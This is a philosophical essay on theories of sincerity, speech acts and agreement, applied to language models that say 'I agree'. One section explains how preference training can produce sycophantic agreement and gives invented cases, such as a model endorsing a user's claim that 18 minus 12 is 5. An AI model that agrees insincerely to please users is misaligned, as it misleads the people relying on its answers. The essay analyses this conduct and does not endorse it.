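# Expressive and commitment accounts of sincerity, applied to language models that say "I agree"

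## What someone does by saying "I agree"

A sincere speaker means what they say, and philosophers of language have two main ways of explaining what that involves. On the expressive account, a speaker is sincere when they have the state of mind their words express, so a sincere "I'll be there" requires an intention to be there. Commitment accounts, a looser group, tie sincerity to taking responsibility for one's words, which means being ready to defend a claim when challenged or to do what one promised. An honest person usually meets both standards, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, might meet one without the other. These programs often say "I agree", and nobody has settled whether they have intentions or whether anyone can hold them responsible for what they say.

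Both accounts concern acts, so one has to know what a speaker was doing by saying "I agree" before asking whether it was sincere. Speakers can use the phrase to do more than one thing.

### Speech acts and how they fail

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising, warning or resigning. The name and much of the idea come from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* offers a rough test, which is whether a person can perform the act by saying, and meaning, that they are performing it. Resigning passes because a person can resign by saying "I resign", but convincing fails because saying "I convince you" doesn't convince anyone.

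Every speech act has a content, which is what the speaker puts forward, and a force, which is how they put it forward. Someone who says "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be predicting, ordering or threatening, but the content is the same each time. Force doesn't determine content either, since we can't tell what someone promised just from knowing that they made a promise.

"I agree" is an awkward case because the words have almost no content of their own. They get their content, and much of their force, from what the other person has just said. In reply to "The roof leaks", "I agree" endorses a claim, but in reply to "You fix the roof on Sunday and I'll cook", it accepts a plan and commits the speaker to fixing the roof.

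Austin sorted the ways a speech act can go wrong into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the act does not take place. Someone without the authority to name an ocean liner does not name it by standing in front of it and declaring it the *Noam Chomsky*. A bet misfires if the other party doesn't take it up, so saying yes sometimes completes another person's act. Someone who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has not made a promise, even though the sentence is a suitable one for making it.

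An abuse is an act that does take place but falls short of a standard for acts of its kind. The encyclopedia's example is a promise to meet for lunch tomorrow from a speaker who hasn't the least intention of going. The promise exists, and it is defective because it is insincere. (John Searle later gave each kind of act its own sincerity condition, the state of mind it calls for: belief for an assertion, intention for a promise.)

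### Three kinds of assent

Assent is saying yes to something that another person has put forward. English uses one verb, "agree", for at least three versions of it.

Someone can say "I agree" to endorse a claim. If Ana says the bridge is closed and Ben says "I agree", Ben has also asserted that it is closed. He is wrong if the bridge is open, and he owes some kind of answer to anyone who asks how he knows, but he hasn't committed himself to doing anything about the bridge.

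Someone can say "I agree" to undertake to do something, as when Ana asks Ben to pick her up at the airport and he agrees. What matters is whether he turns up, since he has made no claim that could be right or wrong. Ben now has an obligation to Ana, who has none in return and can release him from his. As Brendan de Kenessey points out in *Promises, Offers, Requests, Agreements* (2022), Ben would have had much the same obligation if he had promised the lift unasked, or had offered it and Ana had accepted.

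A speaker can also say "I agree" to accept terms that bind both sides. In de Kenessey's version of the airport case, the driver gets dinner in exchange for the ride. Each person then owes the other something, and neither can cancel the arrangement alone.

The orthodox view in philosophy, which has a well-known critic, is that an agreement is an exchange of promises. On this view, accepting terms is only an undertaking that each party makes once.

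### Is an agreement just two promises?

Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argued against the orthodox view with the help of a dog. Mike asks Jane what she'd say to his walking Fido at three and her feeding him at five. "That's fine," says Jane. Suppose this were a pair of promises. Mike would then have an obligation from the moment he spoke, before Jane had taken on anything, whereas in the real case both obligations seem to arrive together when Jane answers. Gilbert thought a different problem more serious. If Mike skips the walk, he has broken his own promise, but he can't break Jane's, so hers remains as a "dangling obligation" to feed the dog. An agreement doesn't work that way, according to Gilbert: when one side breaks it, neither obligation remains. (Fido still needs his dinner, but Jane no longer owes it to Mike.)

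In a companion paper, Gilbert tried a series of cleverer promises to see whether they could do better, and de Kenessey (2017) goes through the main ones in *Joint Practical Deliberation*. In one, Peter is to groom Tibbles and Rita is to walk Fido. Peter says "I promise to groom Tibbles, if you promise to walk Fido", and Rita promises. Both obligations begin when Rita speaks. But Peter and Rita then have a pair of ordinary promises, and each promise still binds if the other is broken.

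The two promises can be made interdependent if each person promises to do their part if the other does theirs. Peter promises to make it true that if Rita walks Fido, he grooms Tibbles, and Rita promises to make it true that if Peter grooms Tibbles, she walks Fido. But both conditionals are also true if neither person does their part, so Peter and Rita can keep their promises by doing nothing. If they had agreed to do these things and neither did, both would have failed to do something they had reason to do. De Kenessey considers this problem fatal, since it is hard to see how else to make two promises interdependent.

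Gilbert proposes that an agreement is a joint decision. Each party expresses willingness to be committed together with the other, and once it is out in the open between them that both have done so, a single commitment binds them both. A person can cancel a personal decision just by changing their mind, but neither party can cancel a joint commitment without the other. Because there is only one commitment, the parties' obligations begin and end together.

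Bach (1995), in *Terms of agreement*, defended the orthodox view. He objected that Gilbert's examples are exchanges of promises only in a weak sense of "exchange". Massin and Tieffenbach (2017), in *The Metaphysics of Economic Exchanges*, report that on Bach's own account an offer is a promise with a conditional content ("I promise that, if you do this, I will do that"), and to accept it is to promise unconditionally to do what the offer asks for.

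Suppose Peter promises to groom Tibbles if Rita walks Fido, and Rita promises to walk Fido. They can no longer both keep their promises by staying on the couch, because Rita's promise is unconditional, and once she keeps it Peter has to groom Tibbles. If Rita defaults, Peter owes nothing, which also seems right. But if Peter defaults first, Rita is still bound by her promise. *Two Theories of Agreement* (2007) identifies this problem with pairing a conditional undertaking with an unconditional one. One could accept the problem, look for undertakings that avoid it, or stop analysing agreements in terms of undertakings, and the paper argues for the last option. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) keeps the promises but explains their interdependence in terms of causes and motives. On its account, each party promises because she believes that she will do so if and only if the other does. That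 explains why neither would promise alone, but it doesn't obviously explain why Rita is released from her promise once Peter has failed to groom Tibbles.

The dispute depends on how objectionable that leftover obligation is. Someone who thinks Rita should walk the dog regardless can keep Bach's simpler account. For most everyday bargains, Gilbert's intuition seems better. If it is right, accepting terms is a distinct kind of act, and a speaker's ability to make a promise does not by itself show that they can enter an agreement.

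### Chat models and the pull towards yes

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. The resulting output resembles human speech so closely that it often gives an impression of linguistic competence, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) observes. In one common method for the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the chat model to give answers that the program scores highly. Some developers have an AI system do part of the judging. Either way, the training rewards answers that the judge likes, and people like hearing that they are right. If raters favour pleasing answers over correct but unwelcome ones even slightly too often, the model learns to do the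 same. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the outcome as politeness towards people combined with indifference to truth. That overstates the problem, since raters also mark down the errors they notice, but the training does push models in that direction. One result is sycophantic agreement, in which a model endorses a user's claim that contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites some who argue that they cannot, and others who think they may be capable only of assertions. The three invented exchanges below therefore specify only what the model outputs, and leave open what speech act, if any, it performs.

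In the *subtraction exchange*, a user writes that 18 minus 12 is 5 and asks whether the model agrees. The model replies, "Yes, I agree," which has the form of an endorsement. The right answer is 6, which the same model gives when a user simply asks what 18 minus 12 is.

In the *fifty-files exchange*, a user gives a model access to a folder and asks it to open all fifty files one by one, instead of sampling a few and guessing at the rest. The model replies, "Agreed, I'll open each one in turn." The reply has the form of an undertaking, and a log of the model's actions would show whether it opened the files.

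The *offer exchange* is between a model and its deployer, the company or person who puts the model to use and sets its instructions and tools. The deployer writes, "If you report every fault you find in our test code, we will have an engineer read each report." The model replies, "I accept."

For an agreement to exist, Bach's account requires the model's last reply, "I accept", to be an unconditional promise to report the faults. Gilbert's requires it to express willingness to enter a joint commitment, which neither the model nor the deployer could then leave without the other's consent. For Massin and Tieffenbach, accepting an offer just is fulfilling its condition, so the words hardly matter. Suppose Julie offers to teach Paul modal logic for a fee and Paul says he'll pay tomorrow. Julie may reply that she wants a payment, not a promise of one, which she could not properly say if his promise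 had already been an acceptance. By that reasoning, the model accepts by reporting faults, and its "I accept" is at most a counter-offer, unless the deployer was tacitly asking for a promise.

Gilbert allows that two strangers could form an agreement by e-mail, with one proposing that each answer all the other's messages and the other writing back "Yes", so the medium is no obstacle. She distinguishes an agreement from an "act of agreement", which is behaviour, such as a nod or a "Sure", that would be enough for entering an agreement if the other conditions hold. A language model's "I accept" on a screen easily meets the behavioural requirement. It is harder to establish whether the model has any willingness for the words to express.

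### Did it happen, was it sincere, does it bind?

We can ask whether each of these replies was an act of agreeing, whether it was sincere, and whether it is binding. The lunch promise shows that these are separate questions, though people easily confuse them, as in "it didn't mean it, so it never really agreed."

Suppose Tom promises to meet Priya for lunch tomorrow but has no intention of going. His promise is insincere but still binds him, for reasons that philosophers dispute, and telling Priya afterwards that he never meant it would only make things worse. If Tom says the same words in his sleep, he hasn't promised anything, so there is nothing for him to be sincere about or to keep. If Priya's brother threatens to hurt Tom unless he promises, and Tom promises out of fear but fully intends to go, the promise looks sincere, yet on the standard view it doesn't bind him. Some philosophers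 go further and say he made no promise at all. Gilbert rejects both positions for agreements, holding that a coerced agreement is a real agreement and carries an obligation, and believes that similar arguments work for promises.

Tom's sincerity doesn't depend on whether he actually goes to lunch. If he means to go and then forgets, he was not insincere, but he is in breach because he failed to do what he committed himself to. If he lies to Priya and then turns up anyway because he is hungry, he was insincere but did not commit a breach.

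## Sincerity as voicing a state one has

On the expressive account, Tom's lunch promise was insincere because he didn't intend to go. Other insincere speakers likewise lack the state they voice. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) calls this the orthodox view among philosophers, and it is also close to common sense. But it has difficulty with speakers who are wrong about their own minds, and a sincere promise may require more than an intention to keep it.

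### Which state goes with which act

To apply the account, one has to know which state each kind of act expresses. Besides pairing assertion with belief and promising with intention, John Searle paired requests with desire and thanks with gratitude, in a passage that Eriksson quotes. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, adds that an apology expresses regret, and he sorts many other acts in the same way. Vows, threats and pledges, for instance, go with promises because they all express intentions. The account then comes to this:

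*A speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind that acts of that kind express.*

A speaker is therefore sincere if and only if they have the state they voice, whether or not they are right. In *Assertion, Complexity and Sincerity*, McKenna imagines Catriona looking out of her window at a lot of white stuff and saying that there is snow outside. The snow is fake, so she is wrong, but it would be odd to call her insincere, because she believes what she says.

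Searle uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that helps to explain why assertions and promises call for different states. A man shops in a supermarket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the man takes pork chops and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can correct the mistake by changing the word. If the shopper's own list says "bacon", he can't correct his mistake that way, because his job was to buy what the list said. An assertion works like the detective's list and a promise like the shopper's. Beliefs and intentions differ in the same way. Someone whose belief doesn't fit the facts should change the belief, but someone who hasn't yet done what they intend should do it. "I agree" can express a belief, as an assertion does, or an intention, as a promise does.

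Searle's pairing of requests with desire is the least settled of his pairings. On his account, a speaker who tells someone to go home without wanting them to go is insincere. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *Authentic Speech and Insincerity*, cites several theorists who think this can't happen because anyone who issues a directive wants the hearer to comply. Unnsteinsson thinks it can happen, but that the directive is then fake rather than insincere. The two pairings that matter most for assent, assertion with belief and promising with intention, have wider support.

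### Expressing a state one lacks

On this account, an insincere speaker expresses a state they don't have, and whether that is possible depends on what "express" means. One might say that Tom didn't express an intention, because he had none. Mitchell Green's definition fits this usage. As Witek (2021) sets it out in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, a person expresses a state only if they are in it and something they do both shows and signals it. To show a state is to give others good enough evidence to know about it. A signal is something whose function is to carry information, whether evolution or a person gave it that function. A shiver shows that someone is cold but doesn't signal it, because the function of shivering is to warm the body. A smile from someone who feels friendly both shows and signals friendliness. A fake smile signals friendliness but doesn't show or express it, because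 the person doesn't feel friendly.

If we put Green's notion of expression into the biconditional, nobody could express a belief they didn't have, so nobody could express one insincerely. We would also need another way to identify the belief a liar lacks. Green suggests that "Thanks" from an ungrateful person is "expressive of" gratitude without expressing it, but Eriksson objects that Green leaves it unclear how the two notions are related.

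In *Expression*, Wayne Davis (2009) has a weaker notion, on which expressing a state means providing an indication that it is occurring. As Eriksson explains, an indication gives a well-placed observer a reason to expect something, and such reasons can mislead. The speaker must also be trying to provide the indication. A woman who reaches for her overcoat may give away that she thinks it's raining, but she expresses that belief only if she reaches for the coat in order to indicate it. Tom's promise gave Priya a reason to think he intended to come, and he wanted it to, so by Davis's standard he expressed an intention he didn't have.

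Replying to Green in *Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate*, Davis (2008) accepts that people sometimes show their states by expressing them but denies that they always do. Davis's notion of expression is better than Green's for defining sincerity. Searle also needs something like it, because he holds that a person who promises insincerely still expresses an intention.

Green's notion still helps describe what a sincere speaker achieves. Emotions often show in a face, but beliefs are hard to express without words, so hearers need some reason to trust the words. Green (2019), in *From Signaling and Expression to Conversation and Fiction*, suggests that they have one because a speaker can lose a career or a relationship by making a rash assertion or promise.

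How much the speaker has to intend is less clear. McKenna adopts a demanding condition from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish: the speaker must intend the audience to take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has the state, and to do so by recognising that very intention. Eriksson suspects that convention can largely take the place of this intention. "Sorry" gives people a reason to think the speaker feels regret, even if the speaker didn't mean to give them one, and ordinary declarative sentences may do the same for belief. If he is right, "I agree" can express a belief even when the speaker doesn't intend to reveal anything. Saying the words to test one's voice still wouldn't count, because the speaker wouldn't be asserting anything.

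### Why "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd

G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to assert that one went to the pictures last Tuesday and then add "but I do not believe that I did". Green and Williams explain in *Moore's Paradox, Truth and Accuracy* that he called this a paradox because what the speaker says might be true.

The two halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe it" don't contradict each other, since it could be raining while Ben sits indoors believing that it's dry. On the expressive account, the problem with asserting both is that Ben gives his audience a reason to think he believes it's raining, then tells them that he doesn't.

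The same explanation works for promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises to read *Middlemarch* and adds that they have no intention of doing so. The explanation also predicts that the absurdity should disappear when the speaker is only reporting a promise. As Searle points out, there is nothing wrong with "I promised to do it, but I did not really intend to".

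Moore's paradox therefore gives us a rough test for which state an act expresses. An act expresses a state if it sounds absurd to perform the act while denying that one has the state. "I agree that the bridge is closed, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd in the same way as Moore's sentence, and so does "Agreed, I'll drive you, but I don't intend to."

The test doesn't prove that the expressive account is complete. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" also sounds wrong, even though someone who merely expresses a belief hasn't claimed to know anything. McKenna responds that a person who asserts something also implies that they know it. Silent thought is a harder case. Someone who thinks "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" without saying it is confused in much the same way, but hasn't performed a speech act. Green and Williams look for an explanation that covers belief as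 well as assertion, while the expressive account covers only assertion.

### Michael, Sara and the limits of introspection

People can be wrong about what they like, want or believe. Eriksson uses two such people to challenge both halves of the biconditional.

Michael thinks he likes cherries, but he doesn't. When someone asks him, he says, "Cherries, yummy." He has expressed a liking he doesn't have, so the biconditional implies that he isn't sincere. But he is saying what he believes about himself and doesn't want to mislead anyone. The same is true of a man who says he has forgiven his brother and later realizes he hadn't. If these speakers are sincere, having the expressed state isn't necessary for sincerity.

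Sara thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream, but she actually likes it. She wants to get into an ice cream factory to stop production, and the guards let in only people who love the stuff. So she tells them, "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy." She is sincere according to the biconditional, because she does like it. But she is also trying to deceive the guards about her tastes, and Eriksson thinks most of us would call this a textbook case of insincerity. If so, having the state one voices isn't enough for sincerity.

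A defender of the biconditional can dispute both verdicts. Michael may be insincere without realising it, just as people say false things without realising it, and Sara may be a disingenuous person who happened to say something sincere. The reply is less convincing for Sara, since it implies that she could discover years later that she loves vanilla and conclude that she had been sincere with the guards.

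Eriksson thinks intuitions differ because people have more than one useful conception of sincerity, and he doesn't try to settle the matter. When we praise or blame speakers, we care whether they were trying to be truthful about themselves, but when we want to know what their words reveal about their minds, we care whether they have the state they voiced.

### Believing that one has the state

The philosopher D. H. Mellor proposed that to assert something sincerely is to say what one *believes* one believes. On this account, Michael is sincere because he thinks he likes cherries, and Sara is insincere because she thinks she dislikes vanilla, which matches intuition in both cases.

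Michael Ridge added a further belief, about what the words express. Eriksson illustrates the reason for it with Elvis, who thinks that "Sorry" expresses shame. After offending Priscilla, Elvis feels ashamed but has no regrets, and he says "Sorry". He neither regrets what he did nor thinks he does, but he is honestly trying to tell her how he feels. On Ridge's version of the account:

*A speech act is sincere if and only if its speaker thinks they have the state they think the act expresses.*

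Mistakes like Elvis's are easy to make with "I agree". Suppose Ana says, "We should clean the kitchen tonight," and Ben says, "I agree," meaning only that the kitchen needs cleaning. He then goes to bed, and Ana, who thought he was volunteering, is annoyed. On Ridge's version, Ben is sincere if he believed he was endorsing a claim and thought the claim was true. His sincerity doesn't settle whether he also committed himself to cleaning the kitchen.

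Ridge's version requires less accuracy from speakers than the original does, but more reflection. Michael can be sincere while wrong about himself, so sincerity doesn't require strict self-knowledge, but it does require beliefs about one's own states. Someone who believes that it's raining, but has no view about whether they believe it, can't sincerely say that it's raining.

Eriksson acknowledges that this may exclude very young children from being sincere, because they don't yet adequately understand minds, including their own. He has some sympathy with that result. It still seems harsh to deny that a small child is sincere when she says the dog is hungry because she thinks it is, and calling her insincere would be worse. Anyone who accepts Ridge's version should therefore allow that a speech act can be neither sincere nor insincere.

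Ridge's account also makes sincerity less informative to hearers. Suppose Ana needs a lift to the airport and Ben sincerely says, "I'll drive you." The original account implies that he intends to drive her, but Ridge's implies only that he thinks he does. Ana may think well of him for that, but she needs to know whether he actually intends to drive her.

Bernard Williams thought that sincerity usually takes much less reflection. In a passage that Eriksson quotes, he wrote that at its most basic it is "simply openness, a lack of inhibition". People are disposed to say what they believe, and a sincere speaker mostly lets that disposition operate, while a liar has to adjust what they would otherwise have said. This account fits the child with the hungry dog, who doesn't need to examine her beliefs before voicing them.

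Lack of inhibition doesn't guarantee that a speaker has the right state, though. People blurt out that there is milk in the fridge and correct themselves a second later. A man who can't face the truth may say without hesitation that his girlfriend isn't having an affair, even though at some level he knows she is. Plenty of sincere speech is also slow and careful, especially when it answers a hard question about oneself. Williams apparently thought that a sincere assertion still requires the belief, so his remark is most useful for explaining why people so often meet the expressive standard without trying. He also held that insincere assertions, unlike sincere ones, must aim to affect what the hearer believes, a contrast that Richard Moran rejects.

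Both the original account and Ridge's version can count a speaker as sincere when he misleads people by telling the truth. In a story that Williams retells, persecutors meet St Athanasius rowing on a river and ask him where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he says, and rows on. He believes this and knows that he believes it, so he is sincere on both accounts. Eriksson describes a stricter kind of sincerity, in which the speaker wants the hearer to know what state the speaker takes himself to be in, and doesn't want the hearer to infer some other state that the speaker thinks he lacks. Athanasius isn't sincere in this sense, because his answer suggests that he doesn't know where Athanasius is.

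### Intending to, and expecting to

Another of Eriksson's characters, David, keeps sleeping with other women and promising his wife that he will stop. Each time, he thinks he intends to stop. That makes him sincere on Ridge's version and, if he really has the intention, on the original account too. But David should know by now that he will fail, and Eriksson thinks this undermines his sincerity in the stricter sense, which sometimes requires a speaker to have good grounds for expressing the state. If David had just come back from treatment, his promise would be easier to take seriously.

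On Searle's account, the sincerity of a promise depends only on whether the speaker intends to keep it. Marsili (2016) argues in *Lying by promising* that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, so a promiser must also meet the sincerity condition for assertion. A promise is therefore insincere if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it, believes that they won't, or both.

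Suppose a mechanic promises to repair a car by next week. He intends to do his best, but the damage is so serious that he thinks he will almost certainly fail. He has the intention that Searle requires, yet Marsili counts the promise as insincere because the mechanic also asserts that he will repair the car by then, and he doesn't believe it. Moore's paradox supports this result, since "I promise to fetch you at six, but I don't believe I will" sounds about as absurd as "I promise to fetch you at six, but I don't intend to".

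The speaker doesn't have to be certain. Someone who thinks that Borges probably wrote *The Invention of Morel*, and says that he did, is wrong but isn't lying. Marsili counts an assertion as sincere if the speaker is more confident that it is true than that it is false. Most people who promise to be somewhere by six meet that condition, even though they know traffic might delay them.

Some philosophers think it is irrational to intend to do something that one believes one won't do. On their view, the mechanic may be irrational rather than insincere. Marsili replies that a person can rationally intend to do something very unlikely, as long as they aren't certain of failing. For example, someone who promises for the fifth time to give up smoking seems able to rationally intend to do it.

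Some of Marsili's formulations make a promise insincere when the speaker doesn't intend to keep it, and others when the speaker intends *not* to keep it. The difference seldom matters for people, but it would for a speaker with no intentions of any kind. Such a speaker's promises would all be insincere under the first kind of formulation, but not under the second.

Marsili ran three online experiments with Miklos Kurthy to find out what ordinary speakers think. In each one, native English speakers read about Coco promising Baba either that he won't drink or that he'll repair Baba's car.

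In the first experiment, 166 US residents each read one version of one story and answered yes or no to whether Coco had told a lie. When Coco neither intended nor expected to keep his promise, 38 of 40 people called it a lie in the drinking story and 39 of 41 in the repair story. In the other version of the drinking story, Coco didn't intend to keep the promise but thought he probably would, and 40 of 44 called it a lie. In the other version of the repair story, he intended to fix the car but expected to fail. Fewer people called that a lie, but most still did (30 of 41).

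A yes-or-no question might have forced people to overstate their view, so in the second experiment 104 participants used a seven-point scale. Of the 25 who read that Coco lacked only the intention, 21 leaned towards calling the promise a lie, as did 22 of the 25 who read that he lacked only the belief. The third experiment, with 55 participants, used only these two versions and let people say separately whether Coco had been deceptive, in case they were using "lie" just to express disapproval. Even so, 24 of 26 called the promise a lie when he lacked the intention, and 26 of 29 did when he lacked the belief.

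These results count against the view that only the intention matters. They are weaker evidence about sincerity, because participants judged whether Coco had *lied*, and inferring insincerity from that relies on Marsili's definition of a lying promise. The experiments also had no version in which Coco both intended and expected to keep his word, so they don't show how often people would call a fully sincere promise a lie. The missing intention always came with the drinking story and the missing belief with the repair story, so the lower figure for the mechanic in the first experiment could reflect the story as much as the missing mental state. Marsili suggests that people may also have blamed the mechanic less because he at least meant to try.

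Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, thinks intention is too weak for a different reason. In Liberman's view, a person who promises to do something expresses that they have *resolved* to do it. A driver who intends to collect Ana, but would drop the plan if offered a better way to spend the evening, presumably hasn't resolved to collect her.

### What a sincere "I agree" requires

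To endorse a claim sincerely, a speaker must believe it. Liking the person who made the claim, or thinking that agreeing will do no harm, isn't enough. In the subtraction exchange, the model's "Yes, I agree" is sincere only if the model believes that 18 minus 12 is 5. On Ridge's version, the model must instead believe that it has this belief and that its words express it.

The speaker's state matters more in an endorsement than in most assertions. Unnsteinsson distinguishes sincerity, which for an assertion means believing what one says, from genuineness, which means wanting the hearer to come to believe it too. When Ana says that the bridge is closed and Ben agrees, he can hardly be trying to convince her, since she already believes it. She mainly learns from his answer that he believes it too. If he doesn't believe it, she has learned nothing about the bridge and may now be surer of her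 claim than she should be.

To undertake something sincerely, a speaker must intend to do it. McKenna, following Searle, lists agreeing alongside promising and vowing as acts that express an intention. The intention must match the details of the undertaking. In the fifty-files exchange, the model must intend to open each file in turn, not just to produce a plausible summary of the folder. If Marsili is right, the model must also not believe it will fail. A model that intended to open all fifty files but expected to run out of time after thirty would be in the mechanic's position.

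The requirements for sincerely accepting terms depend on what an agreement is. If it is an exchange of promises, each party must intend to do their part. On Bach's version, the person making the offer need only intend to do their part if the other does what the offer asks, while the person accepting must intend to do theirs unconditionally. On Gilbert's account, the parties express willingness to enter a joint commitment, so they must have that willingness. But people can be willing to enter a commitment they don't plan to honour, as when a tenant gladly signs a lease while planning to skip the last month's rent.

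Accepting terms seems to express an intention to keep them, because "I accept your terms, and I have no intention of keeping them" sounds as absurd as the corresponding promise. In this respect, acceptance differs from most of the acts Searle calls declarations, such as resigning or declaring war, which change how things stand when the right person performs them. Searle gives most of these acts no sincerity condition. An official who resigns while longing to stay has still resigned, and hasn't been insincere in doing so. If accepting terms were purely an act of this kind, nobody could do it insincerely.

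Searle's umpire example shows that an act can both change a situation and have a sincerity condition. When the umpire calls a player out, the player is out for the purposes of the game, but the umpire has also made a claim about what happened and can be lying. Accepting terms could work similarly, with sincerity depending on an intention rather than a belief. The tenant's acceptance would then be insincere, however happily he signed. In the offer exchange, the model's "I accept" would be sincere only if it intended to report every fault it found in the test code.

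## Sincerity as taking responsibility for one's words

When Ben tells Ana that the bridge is closed, she can ask him how he knows, and she can complain if she takes a long detour and then learns that it was open. Commitment theories explain assertion in terms of this responsibility, without reference to what the speaker believes. They could therefore support a rival account of sincerity, but that account would have to distinguish sincere speakers from liars, who take on the same responsibility.

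### What a speaker takes on by asserting something

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, quotes his remark that an assertion makes the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" if it isn't true, unless the speaker has a good excuse. The penalties are mostly informal. People stop relying on someone who gets things wrong, and they may think less of that person.

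Robert Brandom, writing in the 1980s and 1990s, put more weight on reasons. As Kissine (2008) explains in *Assertoric Commitments*, Brandom thinks someone who asserts a claim allows other people to repeat it and use it to support further claims. In return, the speaker has to be able to justify it. If Ana passes on the news about the bridge and a neighbour asks how she knows, she can refer the neighbour to Ben.

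Marsili argues that an asserter takes on two responsibilities, which theorists have often conflated. One is *accountability*, or liability to criticism if the claim is false. The other is *discursive responsibility*, a duty to defend or retract the claim when someone appropriately challenges it.

A speaker can have either responsibility without the other. At a dinner with colleagues, a man bets that the absent Maria and Luigi are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can say he was only guessing, so he has no duty to show that the claim is true. But if he never invited Maria and had begged Luigi to stay at the office, his colleagues could criticise him for what he suggested, so he is accountable for it. Someone who agrees to argue, after Jonathan Swift, that it is commendable to eat children is in the opposite position. He has to answer objections, but it would be silly to blame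 him for the claim being false.

Marsili's test for discursive responsibility is whether a hearer can properly ask "Is that true?" or "How do you know?" Brandom recognises only contradictory claims as challenges, such as "No, Prospero brought a bottle of Chianti" in reply to someone who said he brought Prosecco. Marsili's questions are more useful for telling assertions from weaker acts. Someone who asserts that Luca kissed Mara can't brush off "Is that true?" the way someone who only *guesses* it can.

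Commitment doesn't depend on anyone's ability to enforce it. Someone who posts a false claim anonymously may never be criticised, but Marsili considers them accountable because readers would be entitled to criticise them if they learned who wrote it. Anonymity does give readers less reason to trust the post, since its author risks nothing. Excuses don't remove the commitment either. If someone forced Galileo to declare that the Sun goes round the Earth, he still made a false assertion, though nobody should blame him for it.

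Peter Pagin pointed out that taking on these responsibilities isn't quite enough for assertion. Someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" has accepted responsibility for the claim without making it. Marsili therefore adds that an asserter must present the claim as true. "I agree that the bridge is closed" meets this condition. In *Lying, speech acts, and commitment* (2020), Marsili lists agreeing among the acts barely distinguishable from plain assertion, and thinks that people can lie by performing them.

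### The liar problem

Suppose Ben thinks the bridge is open but tells Ana it's closed because he wants her to be late. She is entitled to ask how he knows, and to blame him when she finds out. He is just as accountable as if he had believed what he said, and he owes her the same defence of it. If taking on this commitment were enough to make an assertion sincere, every lie would be sincere.

Taking on extra responsibility for a claim doesn't make a speaker more sincere. Another of Marsili's speakers, Giotto, swears that he did not eat the Nutella. The oath exposes him to harsher criticism than a plain denial would, but if he did eat it, swearing makes him no more sincere.

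Accepting less responsibility for a claim doesn't make a speaker insincere, or excuse one who is. Marsili borrows a story from Arico and Fallis about Jamie, who broke Chris's swimming trophy at a party. When Chris asks about it, Jamie blames Mel but warns him not to take her word for it because she was kind of drunk. The warning weakens Jamie's commitment, but she is still lying. A guest who thought she remembered Mel breaking the trophy could give the same warning and be sincere.

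Marsili deals with the liar by leaving sincerity out of the theory of commitment. On this account, a lie is an insincere assertion, and the speaker's belief normally determines whether an assertion is sincere. So Ben's commitment makes his act an assertion, and his belief makes it insincere. Marsili also says that neither accountability nor discursive responsibility obliges a speaker to be sincere. They only give the speaker a motive to be, since defending a claim one thinks is false is awkward and being caught has bad consequences.

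Kissine thinks that Brandom's theory has trouble classifying a lie as an assertion. Brandom requires an asserted claim to belong to a network of justification, in which some claims support it and it supports others. According to Kissine, this requirement excludes too little if weak support is enough. Someone who says "The weather is very nice today!" in pouring rain is being ironic, but the remark would count as an assertion because they could support the literal claim by pointing out that at least it isn't snowing. If the support has to be strict, with true claims following from other true claims, then no false claim belongs to the network and no lie is an assertion. Nor are liars only pretending to assert things, since people who do that, as in fiction, don't become responsible for the truth of what they say, and liars do.

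This objection works if an asserter must *have* a justification, but it is much weaker if they only have to *owe* one, because people can owe what they don't have. Ben owes Ana a justification that he can't honestly give, and she can complain about that, among other things. Kissine's better example against Brandom is a speaker who calls John a liar, admits they can't say why, and offers to bet their life that he is one. Brandom answers that such assertions make sense only as exceptions to a practice in which people can usually ask for reasons.

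### Moran on answering for what one says

Commitment may still explain why hearers care about sincerity. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, rejects a familiar view of what sincerity is and why it matters. On that view, we want people to mean what they say because we want to know what they believe, so sincere speech is a poor substitute for knowing their thoughts directly. The paper begins with the souls in Plotinus's heaven, who have this direct knowledge and so have no need to speak.

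For some assertions, the speaker's beliefs don't matter. A student in an exam outlines the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, playing down the role of slavery. He isn't convinced by the lectures, so Moran counts his answer as insincere. But he isn't trying to mislead his teacher about the war or his own opinions. The teacher only wants to know whether he understood the course. Moran uses the case against Bernard Williams, who held that insincere assertions must aim to misinform.

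The student may not be asserting anything about the war. Marsili's standard for assertion would require him to be open to criticism if the lectures were wrong, and it seems fairer to criticise the lecturer. Even so, Moran is still right more broadly that a speaker's sincerity matters most when they are *telling* someone something, and so asking that person to believe them.

Moran explains what telling adds by contrasting gratitude that shows in a person's face with gratitude that the person expresses. Suppose Ben has helped Ana move house and can see from her face how grateful she is. He may already know her feelings so fully that her thanks would give him no better evidence of them, but he may still want her to thank him. By thanking him, Ana acknowledges her gratitude, addresses it to him and takes some responsibility for his knowing about it, none of which she does just by looking grateful.

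Speech can express a state of mind, and it can also reveal one. A liar expresses a belief he doesn't have, while his choice of words may reveal a contempt for his audience that he would rather hide. He takes responsibility for the belief he claims to have, but his hearers have to infer the contempt.

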